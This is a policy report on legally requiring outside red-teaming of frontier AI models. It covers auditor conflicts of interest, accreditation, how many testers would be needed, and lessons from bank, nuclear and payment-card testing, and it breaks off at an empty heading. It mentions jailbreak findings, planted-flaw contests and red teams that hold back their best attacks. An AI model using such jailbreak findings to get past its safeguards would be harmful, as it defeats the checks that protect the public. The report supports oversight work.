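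Somebody has to build those ten systems and keep their flaws secret. Descriptions of the test may spread once a few teams have taken it, so the body would need new flaws for the next round. The body can also plant only flaws it has thought of, and the most dangerous ones may be of a kind nobody has seen. A team's result in one field may not carry over to another, so a team that had broken safeguards against hacking would need a separate test in biology.

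A contest with planted flaws mainly measures a team's ability to attack. To judge whether the team can assess how much harm a finding could do, and whether it will keep the developer's secrets, a regulator would still have to look at its subject expertise and security procedures. But of the three approaches, only the contest provides direct evidence that a team can find the flaws it is hired to find, and a regulator could use the results to check whether certificates and accreditation predict that ability.

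### When the tested company pays

A skilled team may still have reasons to go easy on a client. If it reports a flaw that delays a profitable launch, the developer can hire someone else next time. An unpaid nonprofit faces a similar pressure if it relies on the developer for early access to models. Even if every firm is honest, the more lenient ones will get most of the work if each developer picks the firm it expects to give it the least trouble.

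The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says its member companies use third-party assessments "where appropriate" to confirm safety claims and supplement their own expertise. Under voluntary arrangements like these, the developer decides whether to invite outside assessors.

The EU Code forbids "financial dependence" but sets no numerical limit on the share of an evaluator's income that may come from one developer. Illinois expressly allows developers to pay their auditors. It bans payment that depends on the audit's outcome, but the audit provision doesn't stop a developer from replacing a strict auditor with a more lenient one a year later.

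Brundage and colleagues would go further. They want audit firms to keep auditing strictly separate from consulting and to avoid relying heavily on any single client. In other fields, the usual warning level is when one client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Such a limit would be hard to meet in frontier AI. A firm that worked only for frontier developers would need at least seven clients of equal size to keep each below 15%. If the EU's duties cover 15 companies, the top of the range the Code's drafters expected, and each hires one such firm, there would be enough clients for only two such firms. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest that the threshold may have to be higher, or that auditors could also work for other kinds of AI company.

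Staff have conflicts of interest as well. Many people who understand frontier models used to work for the developers and own shares in them, which they may be unable to sell quickly if the company is private. Excluding them all could leave too few experts. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, and let others take part if they disclose their holdings. Someone who recently left a developer could do a narrow technical task under someone else's lead instead of waiting out a long cooling-off period.

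### The trial in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on how to pay auditors comes from pollution control. In Gujarat, a state in western India, factories with a high potential to pollute had to hire an outside auditor every year to measure their emissions. The state set educational requirements for auditors and limited how many years in a row one could audit the same factory, but the factory still chose and paid its auditor.

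In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to the new system, while the other 240 went on choosing and paying their own auditors. Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers revisited some of the factories to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

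Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter (dust and soot), but independent engineers who measured the same pollutant found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

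Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one. They evidently knew how to take a reading, so stricter qualifications would not have solved the problem.

AI evaluators face the same basic conflict, because developers also choose and often pay them. The effect may differ in size, because Gujarat's auditors had little public reputation to lose, whereas a well-known AI evaluator that missed an obvious flaw could lose the trust of governments and donors. No comparable trial has measured how often AI evaluators soften their findings.

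The remedy would also be harder to apply to red-teaming. An engineer can repeat an emissions reading with a standard instrument and compare it with a legal limit. A red team that wants to please its client can stop early or avoid its best attacks, then truthfully report that it found no jailbreak. If a second team finds one, it may just have been luckier or more skilled. Repeating even a basic audit could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, by Brundage and colleagues' estimates. The closest equivalent to the engineers' return visits might be to plant a known flaw in the model and check whether the testers report it.

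Random assignment also needs a pool of interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had many auditors who could measure dust. An AI regulator that chose from all auditors at random might send software specialists to test safeguards against biological weapons, so it would have to choose at random from the few teams qualified for each risk. The researchers in Gujarat also made several changes at once, so it is hard to tell how well random assignment or central payment would work if the measurements were not repeated.

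Central payment is easier to copy. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, because philanthropic money is unpredictable and too scarce. The Frontier Model Forum would convene the founding members and provide the first money. A tester paid by the fund would depend less on any one developer, but its income would still come from the industry, which could shrink the fund if testers became too troublesome. A compulsory levy, with someone outside the industry assigning the work, would come closer to what the researchers did in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on alternatives to direct payment by the end of 2026, but under the law Illinois passed in July, the developer is still the paying client.

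### An auditor of auditors

Several groups want a public body to decide who is competent. The European think tank interface has proposed that the AI Office accredit evaluators for their competence, independence and integrity, partly so that developers feel safe sharing information with them. In some countries, accredited firms already test banks' cyberdefenses.

Brundage and colleagues propose tiered accreditation. The basic tier would cover AI systems, auditing methods and ethics, and auditors could add endorsements for specialties such as biosecurity or cybersecurity. Organizations could earn accreditation by having qualified staff and quality-control systems.

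A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" would supervise AI auditors. It would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created after the Enron accounting scandal to oversee auditors of listed companies. The nonprofit would set standards, subject to final government approval, and could fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation. To check an audit's quality, it could have a second auditor repeat the work with the same access. It could pay more than a government agency, which would help it compete with AI companies for staff. Its board would include many people from outside both the AI and auditing industries, and several governments could appoint and remove members.

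Until such a body exists, Brundage and colleagues want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public reports, at least quarterly, on the number of auditors and the quality of their work. One suggested measure is whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. This would expose arbitrary judgments, but not flaws that all the auditors had missed.

Accreditation could do harm if it came too early. The first criteria will tend to reflect how existing firms work, and a large firm can meet requirements for qualified staff and elaborate quality systems more easily than two researchers with a good idea can. Many of Brundage's coauthors work for organizations that evaluate AI or might audit it, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard also comes from established evaluators, and OpenAI has published recommendations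 for outside evaluations that it hopes will inform emerging standards. These organizations know the work best, but they all have an interest in what the rules require.

A strict scheme might shut out some of the best attackers. Entrants in the 2025 agent competition needed no degree or accreditation to succeed, and they broke every model. The EU Code leaves room for such people because its definition of an independent evaluator covers individuals as well as organizations.

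Brundage and colleagues share part of this concern. They warn against locking in immature methods and would let unaccredited people do limited work within an audit, such as technical analysis. They also want to train academic researchers, including graduate students, as auditors. But an unaccredited researcher would still need an invitation from an accredited firm, and the lead auditor would decide how much weight the researcher's findings get in the report.

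Leaving the market open also creates a problem, because a developer could hire any obliging firm that calls itself a red team. A regulator could reduce both problems by requiring accreditation only for the lead auditor who signs the report, and letting anyone qualify as an attacker by passing a test of finding planted flaws. The regulator would have to pay for the test, because a fee would keep out the same independent researchers. It would also have to retest everyone often, including established firms, because the attacks a team used to pass may no longer work a year later.

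## Are there enough qualified testers?

There are probably enough qualified outsiders to test the leading companies' flagship models, but not to test every frontier model for every serious risk. On simple assumptions, testing 30 models a year would take about 44 full-time people, fewer than the British government's institute already employs. The harder problems are that some of the necessary skills are very rare and that companies often launch models within weeks of each other.

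### Who can do the testing now

The UK AI Security Institute reports having more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put its total staff at only about 100. The institute's director wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) that it had tested more than 30 frontier models. Some of its staff do other work, such as studying how AI influences people's views. In October 2026, the British government announced another £120 million for the institute (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

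CAISI, the American counterpart, received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts the British institute's budget at about eight times that, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts it at almost six times. The higher ratio fits the published £66 million better, at about $1.30 to the pound. Transformer also reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff, which suggests that CAISI has a few dozen people.

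NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. This figure can't be compared directly with Beaumont's for the British institute, because NIST counted evaluations and Beaumont counted models, and one model can go through several evaluations. Neither figure shows how many of the tests were red-teaming. Experts from other US agencies can take part in CAISI's evaluations, so it can draw on more people than it employs.

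Associated Press reported in November that CAISI had no permanent director, had lost staff and had stopped publishing its findings. (The government has also renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.) Transformer notes that the safety reports for GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. But CAISI can test models in classified settings, so public documents may understate what it finds.

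The European AI Office adds to both the supply of testers and the demand for them, since the Commission may appoint independent experts to examine a model. Those experts would come largely from the same small pool that companies use, which includes independent groups such as METR, Apollo Research and FAR.AI, and specialist firms such as Irregular and Gray Swan. There appears to be no public count of their red-teamers. A company also can't always replace one group with another. Anthropic and OpenAI have both used Irregular for hacking tests, so they could end up competing for the same staff if they launched models in the same month.

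### Why AI companies have most of the talent

AI companies can pay more than governments. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told a House hearing in July 2026 that this makes testing experts even harder to recruit than other government staff, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, but gives no source.

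The companies also have most of the computing power. In a dataset of leading AI supercomputers compiled by the research group Epoch AI, industry's share of computing power rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Testers need computing power because a model's full abilities may show only after many long attempts at a task. UK AISI warned in July 2026 that low-budget tests can understate how well a model can hack, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026)). According to Hatheway, the outside tester METR receives computing credits from AI developers it works with, which lets it run more tests but makes it partly dependent on the companies it is testing.

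Some people move from AI companies to public institutes. UK AISI's chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to work at OpenAI. But experience at a developer can count against a candidate. In April 2026, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days as CAISI's director. Transformer reports that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic.

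Strict independence rules can make the shortage worse. NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, warned during the Biden administration that demand for evaluators who are both competent and fully independent could exceed supply. Looser rules would let more people qualify but might make audits less effective. NTIA noted that the Mozilla Foundation had raised a similar concern about the EU's audits of large online platforms, because many likely auditors already had ties to the industry.

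### How many testers would be needed

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects that by the start of 2027 developers will have trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's and New York's laws, and by the start of 2030 more than 200. It extrapolates from trends in investment, chip performance and the number of models. The projections are uncertain, ranging from about 10 models in the low scenario to 80 in the high scenario by 2027, and from 61 to 528 by 2030.

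Suppose a law required outsiders to test 30 such models a year for four kinds of risk, with four people spending 20 working days on each risk in each model. That would take 30 × 4 × 4 × 20 = 9,600 person-days. If a full-time tester works 220 days a year, the law would require about 44 testers. Testing 200 models would require about 290.

Epoch AI's figures, however, are running totals, not yearly releases. Epoch AI projected about 10 models by the start of 2026, so only about 20 of the 30 would be new that year. The total then roughly doubles every year, so about 120 models would be new in 2029. Regulators would need 290 testers only if they also had to retest most of the older models that year.

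But Epoch AI counts a model only once, however many versions the developer makes by training it further. For instance, it treats DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as a single model because DeepSeek built R1 from V3. A red team might have to test both, since further training can change what a model refuses and what it can do. If each model had three such updates a year, and each update took half as much work to test as the original, the total work would be two and a half times as large.

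| Tests in one year | Person-days | Full-time testers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 new models | 6,400 | 29 |
| 30 models | 9,600 | 44 |
| 30 models, each with three half-length retests | 24,000 | 109 |
| 120 new models | 38,400 | 175 |
| 200 models | 64,000 | 291 |
| 200 models, each with three half-length retests | 160,000 | 727 |

The EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations covers more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimates that 103 to 306 models will exceed it by the end of 2028. Testing all of them once in the same year would take 150 to 445 people. The Commission could reduce the number of testers needed by raising the threshold, as the Code's drafters urged.

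Demand for testers would also exceed the annual average in the busiest weeks. If 10 of the 30 models needed testing in the same 20 working days, the job would take 10 × 4 × 4 = 160 people at once. A pool of 44 could fully test only two of the ten. The developers of the other eight would have to wait or release their models untested. Such overlaps are realistic, since Anthropic launched Fable 5 and OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 within two months of each other in 2026.

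A shortage of rare specialists limits testing further. Suppose only four people have the knowledge and security clearance to test for nuclear risks. Working as one team, they could complete eleven 20-day tests a year, leaving 19 of the 30 models untested for that risk. Hiring more hacking experts wouldn't help. In November 2026, US Representative Josh Gottheimer argued that outside testing organizations lack the capacity and clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

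These figures all leave out the time testers need to prepare, write reports and learn new methods, so the true numbers are probably higher. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a basic audit costs $300,000 to $600,000. At that price, auditing 30 models would cost roughly $9 million to $18 million, and auditing 200 would cost roughly $60 million to $120 million. CAISI's entire budget would barely cover 30 of the cheapest audits.

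### When a company finds no evaluator

Under the EU's Code of Practice, a company that searches for a qualified outside evaluator but fails to appoint one may still release its model. This exception is reasonable because, without it, a shortage of testers could keep a fairly harmless model off the market and allow the few available firms to charge very high prices.

The exception also lets companies benefit from a shortage. Suppose an outside test would cost $600,000 and might reveal a flaw that delayed the launch by a month. A company that finds no evaluator avoids the expense and the risk of delay, so it has little reason to offer a higher fee or wait for a busy team. It can also make the shortage worse by hiring the best outside testers, which improves its internal testing but leaves fewer outsiders to check its systems.

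Companies have some reasons to search seriously for testers. The AI Office can ask how a company reached its decisions, and customers may prefer a model that outsiders have tested. A regulator could strengthen these incentives by requiring any company that uses the exception to pay the typical price of the missing test into a training fund. It could also require the company to have the model tested as soon as a team is free. The company would then save no money by using the exception, but it could still launch before the test.

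Gottheimer's proposed American AI Security Act, introduced in November 2026, has a similar weakness. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to certain models before release, and the agency would have 30 days to review each one, with a possible 30-day extension. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Congress could therefore undermine even a strict law by funding too few reviewers.

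### Ways to expand capacity

Public institutes can hire people with security clearances and don't need developers as clients, but they take time to build and depend on political support. UK AISI had been testing models for about two years when Beaumont reported the total of more than 30. In June 2026, a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would authorize $20 million a year for CAISI from 2027 through 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the center needs closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the center could hire, so even with a larger budget it might not be able to hire enough of them. By mid-September, the bill had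 not reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

That delay matters because other laws may soon increase demand. Illinois's required audits begin in 2028, and the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, would subject frontier developers to review by independent verification organizations. Many of the people qualified to do this work now red-team models.

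An industry levy could raise money faster than annual government budgets. If 15 companies equally shared the $18 million cost of 30 basic audits at the higher price, each would pay $1.2 million a year, or about 0.24% of revenue for a company at Illinois's $500 million revenue threshold. But a levy doesn't create experts, so at first much of the money might go into higher pay for people who already do the work. That would at least help outside groups compete with AI companies for staff.

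Sharing makes better use of existing specialists. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia or subcontract work they can't do themselves, so a single biosecurity team could serve several audit firms. CAISI already coordinates experts from across the US government through a task force called TRAINS. A shared team would spend less time idle between launches, but it would still be overbooked when launches coincide. If it overlooked a type of attack, every evaluator that relied on it would miss it too.

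Training new testers takes longest. Testers can qualify under the Code with three years of relevant work experience, so someone who started in December 2026 would qualify this way only in December 2029, just before Epoch AI expects the number of models to pass 200. The House science committee has approved a bill to fund training for people who build trustworthy AI, but graduates may still choose to work for developers. Kratsios wants to recruit experts for "tours of duty", short periods of government service. This would bring in experienced people within months, but they might be reluctant to criticize a company they hope to rejoin.

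Finding skilled testers is quicker than training new ones. Public contests can do this cheaply. The prizes in the 2025 agent competition cost less than the lowest estimate for one basic audit. Such contests find people who can attack a model but not people who can judge whether its advice on biological weapons would work, so they can't relieve the shortage of subject experts.

Automation could allow fewer people per test, since AI can already do much of the attacking. If it cut each team from four people to two, testing 200 models would take about 145 people instead of 290. But testers would have to pay for more computing, and for outside groups without free access to the model and the chips, that could become a bigger obstacle than hiring.

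## What has compulsory adversarial testing achieved in other fields?

Banks, nuclear plants and companies that handle payment cards have long had to undergo simulated attacks. These tests have exposed weaknesses, which the owners then had to fix. But no published comparison appears to show that the tests reduced real attacks or the damage from them. Banking is the most useful model for AI because supervisors check the testers' qualifications and monitor the repairs. However, AI systems change faster than banks, and AI systems' flaws are harder to fix.

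| | UK finance (CBEST) | EU finance (Digital Operational Resilience Act) | US nuclear plants | Payment cards (PCI standard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who undergoes the test | Firms that regulators select | Systemically important banks and other large financial firms | All commercial plants and two nuclear fuel facilities | Companies that handle card data, except many small merchants |
| How often | When regulators ask | Normally at least every three years | Every three years | Yearly and after significant changes |
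| Who attacks | Accredited outside companies | Outsiders, or sometimes the firm's own staff | A mock adversary force | Qualified insiders or outsiders |
| Length | About 14 weeks, including planning and review | At least 12 weeks of active testing | Two exercises per inspection | No fixed minimum |
| Do the defenders know? | No | No | Yes | Often |
| After a failure | A repair plan that regulators track | A repair plan that goes to the authority | Stopgap measures, then lasting repairs | Repairs and a repeat test |

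### How the bank tests work

The UK's financial regulators have run CBEST, a programme of threat intelligence-led assessments, since 2014. They can choose a firm as part of routine supervision or after an incident, and firms can volunteer, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*. The European Central Bank published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires large financial firms to undergo such tests every three years, under an article reproduced in Springlex's *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022).

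The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the detailed EU rules and follows TIBER-EU's method. It covers systemically important banks, payment companies that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years, and the largest insurers and trading venues. An authority can exempt a firm whose risks don't justify a test.

All three frameworks use threat-led penetration testing, in which testers imitate the attackers most likely to target a particular firm. Under CBEST, the regulator first chooses services whose failure could harm customers or the financial system, and the bank identifies the systems that support them. An outside intelligence company then studies who might attack the bank and what those attackers could find out about it. The testers turn this research into attack scenarios and try them on the bank's live systems.

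Only a small control group inside the bank knows about the test, so the security staff respond as they would to a real intruder. If the testers get stuck, the control group may give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so they can test the later defenses. The testers must report this help. According to the Bank of England's *CBEST implementation guide*, they should also estimate what they could have achieved with more time, because real attackers have no such deadline. The whole process takes about 9 to 12 months.

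CBEST lead testers need 14,000 hours of penetration testing experience, including 4,000 hours at financial institutions, according to Pen Test Partners' *CBEST Red Teaming*. That is roughly seven or eight years of work, based on the estimate by CREST, the professional body that certifies them, that 10,000 hours takes five to six years. RegTech Analyst's *Prism Infosec joins elite CBEST group to secure UK banks* counted only 16 accredited companies.

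The EU requires less experience of an outside team, which needs a manager with five years' experience and at least two other testers with two years each. Together, they must have taken part in at least five earlier assignments. Banks that the European Central Bank supervises directly must always use outside testers. Other firms may use their own staff if the authority approves, but must hire outside testers for every third test.

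### What the supervisor does

In the EU, the authority approves the scope, the intelligence report and the attack plan. The firm chooses the testers, but it can't sign the contract if the authority considers them unqualified. During the attack, the testers report to the authority at least once a week.

The rules allow for a shortage of qualified testers. In exceptional circumstances, a firm may hire testers who don't meet all the requirements if it takes steps to reduce the added risk. The test still goes ahead, whereas the EU's AI Code of Practice lets developers skip outside evaluation in that situation.

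CBEST also has rules against cheating. Testers must tell the regulator if they suspect that a bank has left vulnerable systems out of the test, warned its security staff or pressed for a favorable report. The regulators encourage banks to change testers between assessments and will question banks that don't.

CBEST has no pass mark. The bank draws up a repair plan, the regulator comments on it, and supervisors then track the repairs, often for six to 12 months or longer. In the EU, the plan must give the root cause of every weakness. The EU authority then issues an attestation about whether the firm carried out the test properly, so a firm can receive one even if the attackers reached every target.

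### Did the banks become safer?

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025) summarizes 13 assessments. The testers' tactics succeeded 469 times, an average of 36 per assessment. The testers found systems without the latest security updates, weak passwords, and passwords that staff had saved in spreadsheets or open folders. Many accounts had more access than necessary. Some monitoring tools missed the early stages of an attack, and some help desks did little to check callers' identities.

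These basic problems keep coming back. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* quotes the regulators as saying their findings "continue to highlight gaps" in firms' foundational defenses. The regulators warn that quick fixes often leave the underlying causes in place, such as poor records of what equipment a firm owns.

The same firms rated themselves above their targets in every area of gathering and using intelligence about attackers. Both findings can be true, since a bank can know a great deal about hostile governments and still store passwords carelessly. But the difference shows why regulators shouldn't rely on self-assessment alone.

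The tests probably made the tested banks somewhat safer, because supervisors checked that the banks carried out their repair plans. The recurring weaknesses don't disprove this, because regulators may test different firms each year, so the reviews can't show whether a particular bank improved. The reviews also don't compare tested firms with untested ones.

Incident figures don't show whether compulsory testing works either. RegTech Analyst reports that cyberattacks on UK financial services rose from 187 in 2021 to 640 in 2023. The rise could reflect more attackers or better reporting, and the figures cover far more firms than CBEST does.

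Regulators can't test every firm at once, so they could get better evidence fairly cheaply by choosing at random which of several similar firms to test first, then comparing the firms' later incidents. Researchers used random assignment to study pollution audits in Gujarat. Serious breaches are rare, so the comparison might need many firms or many years. Regulators could learn sooner by having new testers attack both the firms tested first and those still waiting after a year. The EU could build such a comparison into its first three-year round, which is still under way.

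### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tests whether guards at nuclear plants can stop an armed attack. Plants must be able to defend themselves against the attackers described in a "design-basis threat", which covers their characteristics, equipment and tactics. Most of the details are not public.

Inspectors first walk around the site and play out attacks on a model of it. They then design scenarios that target possible weak points, with help from active-duty members of US Special Operations Command. A mock adversary force tries to reach enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. Both sides use simulated weapons, and a separate guard force keeps protecting the plant.

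The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* covers 33 exercises in 2025. The NRC rated the defense effective in 30, ineffective in two and marginal in one, where the attackers reached some vital equipment but not enough to cause a disaster. According to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program*, the defense was effective in 34 of 38 exercises in 2024. The other four were inconclusive because of anomalies such as guards using unplanned tactics.

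Two of the 67 conclusive exercises were therefore ineffective. If each were an independent trial, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would be about 9%. The real uncertainty is larger, because each site normally hosts two exercises with the same defensive plan. The guards also know an exercise is taking place, so the results may overstate how well they would respond to a surprise attack.

When an exercise reveals a significant deficiency, the plant takes temporary measures while it works on a permanent fix. The NRC recorded eight ineffective exercises from 2018 to 2025 and rated all the resulting findings "Green", meaning of very low security significance. It withholds the details to keep them from attackers, so the public can't judge whether the ratings were too lenient.

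### When a guard company supplied the attackers

The NRC's earlier exercises were less realistic. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, reported in 2003 that plants had often added guards or barriers for the test. The mock attackers had no training in terrorist tactics, and their weapons were unrealistic.

The NRC then introduced a tougher program with a better-trained adversary force. But in 2004 the nuclear industry's trade association chose Wackenhut to supply that force, and Wackenhut also guarded about half of the plants. GAO told Congress that this raised questions about the force's independence. If its members defeated Wackenhut's guards, they could embarrass their own employer and cause it to lose a contract.

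Critics could point to a January 2004 report by the Energy Department's inspector general that said Wackenhut guards at a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee had seen the attack scenarios before a test. The plant was outside the NRC's program, but the case showed that a guard force could get advance information.

The NRC replied that its own staff designed the scenarios and judged the results, and that the industry kept the attackers separate from the guards. These safeguards made it harder to fake a result, but they couldn't ensure that the attackers tried their hardest. In 2005, Congress required exercises at least every three years and told the NRC to mitigate conflicts of interest, but it did not require attackers from outside the industry.

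### Did the mock attacks improve security?

In the 1990s, mock attackers exposed significant weaknesses at nearly half of the American nuclear plants they tested. Plants now rarely fail these exercises, which suggests that security has improved. But after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also ordered stronger defenses at every plant and changed the exercises and how it graded them, so the better results can't be credited to the mock attacks alone. No one can check the results against real attacks either, because no terrorist group has launched an armed assault on an American commercial reactor.

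Records of inspection findings can be misleading. The NRC's security inspections, including those on cybersecurity, produced 123 findings in 2024 and 64 in 2025, a drop of 48%, although the number of inspections fell by only 10%. The NRC attributes much of the drop to fewer findings in areas such as cybersecurity and access control, but also to a change in how it inspects. In June 2025, it told inspectors to examine only the minimum required number of samples unless a plant performed poorly, so some of the drop may reflect flaws that nobody looked for.

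The NRC now plans to give plants more control over the mock attacks. After the 2026–2028 round, it intends to stop running its own exercises and instead observe a single exercise conducted by the plant. The NRC links its wider inspection reforms to a 2025 executive order requiring it to "reduce unnecessary burdens". A plant knows its own weak points best, so it could design a very demanding attack, but it would also have an incentive to design an easier one.

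### Payment cards

Private companies created the best-known rules for protecting payment-card data, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), in 2004. Visa, Mastercard and other card networks enforce it through contracts with banks, and the banks then bind shops and payment processors to it. A company that breaks the rules may be fined or lose the right to accept cards.

The standard requires penetration tests at least once a year and after any significant change to the systems that handle card data. The testers may be employees if they are qualified and organizationally independent of what they test, but the standard sets no minimum years of experience. The company must fix exploitable flaws and repeat the test to confirm the repairs worked. Many small merchants only fill in a questionnaire, and the simplest versions don't require a penetration test.

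These tests are narrower than the banks'. The European Commission notes that conventional penetration tests often examine one system in isolation, while a threat-led test covers an organization's people, processes and technology together. A shop can also reduce what it has to test by separating its card systems from the rest of its network, which is good security if the separation works. The standard requires tests of the separation too, but a tester who looks only at the boundary may miss a route through a supplier or a careless employee.

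The breach at the American retailer Target shows that certification does not guarantee security. In September 2013, an assessor certified that Target met the payment card security standard. Two months later, intruders who had entered through a contractor's account began stealing data from about 40 million cards. Either the assessment had missed something or Target's security had weakened since then.

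A company can pass its annual card-security assessment and then neglect its defenses for months, and many fall out of compliance before the next one. Verizon, which assesses card security and investigates breaches, reported in 2020 that only 27.9% of the organizations it studied in 2019 were still fully compliant when it checked between annual assessments, down from 55.4% in 2016.

Verizon has also said that none of the breached companies its investigators examined was fully compliant at the time of the breach. This is weaker evidence for the standard than it seems, because investigators who know that a company was breached will look hard for a broken rule, and the standard has hundreds of detailed requirements. The payment processor Heartland had passed its assessment in 2008, before it disclosed one of the largest card thefts on record. Visa later removed Heartland from its list of compliant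 companies. If card networks can withdraw a company's compliant status after a breach, the claim that compliant companies don't get breached is almost impossible to disprove.

In a 2011 survey by the Ponemon Institute, 64% of compliant companies reported no card-data breach in the previous two years, compared with 38% of non-compliant ones. But compliant companies may also spend more on security in general, and the survey can't separate the effect of penetration tests from that of the standard's other requirements. Later trends in card fraud are also hard to interpret, because American shops widely adopted chip cards from 2015, which made stolen data less useful for counterfeiting cards. The standard may well have prevented breaches, but this evidence doesn't show how many, or whether the tests contributed.

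### Can developers repair what testers find?

A bank can install a missing security update and check that the attack no longer works. An AI developer can block a reported jailbreak, but similar ones may still work, as with GPT-5.6, and the block may also stop harmless requests, as with Fable 5.

Banks also have the same kinds of weakness year after year, so the contrast isn't absolute. But security specialists know how to prevent most of these weaknesses, and the banks have failed to apply the remedies everywhere. Nobody yet knows how to prevent jailbreaks in general, so a compulsory repair plan would achieve less for a model's safeguards than for a bank's network. It would work better for flaws in the ordinary software around a model, like those that OpenAI quickly fixed in ChatGPT Agent.

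### How long would the results stay valid?

An exercise at a nuclear plant can still be informative three years later because the plant's walls and vital equipment change little in that time. AI systems change much faster, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and they want the finding to expire automatically when those conditions change.

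A test on CBEST's timetable would often finish too late. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and GPT-5.6 in July. A nine-month assessment that began when GPT-5.5 came out would have ended about six months after GPT-5.6 was released. Even the EU's 12-week minimum for active attacks would have taken up most of the time between the two releases.

The card industry's rule is a better fit because it requires a new test after any significant change. Regulators would still have to decide what counts as significant for a model. A small change to a filter could create a serious vulnerability, but a full test after every small change would require more testers than are available. Brundage and colleagues suggest combining occasional in-depth assessments with automated monitoring of the parts that change fastest.

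### Do regulators know what attackers will do?

Bank testers can study criminal groups and hostile governments that have attacked other banks. The NRC specifies the attackers a nuclear plant must be able to stop, which gives all plants a common standard even though no such attack has happened. AI regulators could do the same by specifying, for instance, a novice with an undergraduate biology degree and 40 hours, which would make developers' results easier to compare. But if the regulator underestimated real attackers, every developer could pass and still be vulnerable.

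Attackers can also practice much more easily on a chatbot than on a reactor. They can send a public model thousands of requests from home, then share any jailbreak that works. Terrorists can't rehearse on a real plant, and defeating the guards at one plant wouldn't give anyone control of another. AI testers therefore have to allow for many attackers who learn from one another over time. Banks are in between, because criminals share hacking tools but still have to adapt them to each bank's network.

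### Is the testing profession ready?

CBEST could draw on an established profession. CREST has three levels of exam, for people with about 2,500, 6,000 and 10,000 hours of experience. AI regulators couldn't yet require similar experience in jailbreaking. Someone who had attacked chatbots full-time since ChatGPT came out in November 2022 would have at most about 8,000 hours, well below the 14,000 that CBEST requires of its lead testers. Some people could meet the EU's two-year minimum for ordinary team members, but far fewer could meet its five-year minimum for managers.

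AI regulators could copy one part of the bank model now, the supervisor's check on the testers before the company hires them. This would require officials who can recognize a good red team, but not a profession with decades of history.

The bank model fits best when testers target the company itself. A developer that wants to protect its model weights from theft needs strong passwords, up-to-date software and alert staff, just as a bank does. Experienced bank testers could attack its network in secret with much the same methods, and the developer could fix most of what they found. The testers would have to learn how developers store and use the weights, but they could do this work without knowing how to jailbreak a chatbot.

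## What would a legal duty add, and how could it fail?

A legal duty to red-team would most affect companies that do little testing now, and it could give outside testers access that a company can't simply refuse. The leading developers began attacking their own models before any law required it, so a rule that only required red-teaming would change little for them. A more demanding rule would have to specify what the test must show and what happens when a model fails.

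### What developers already do

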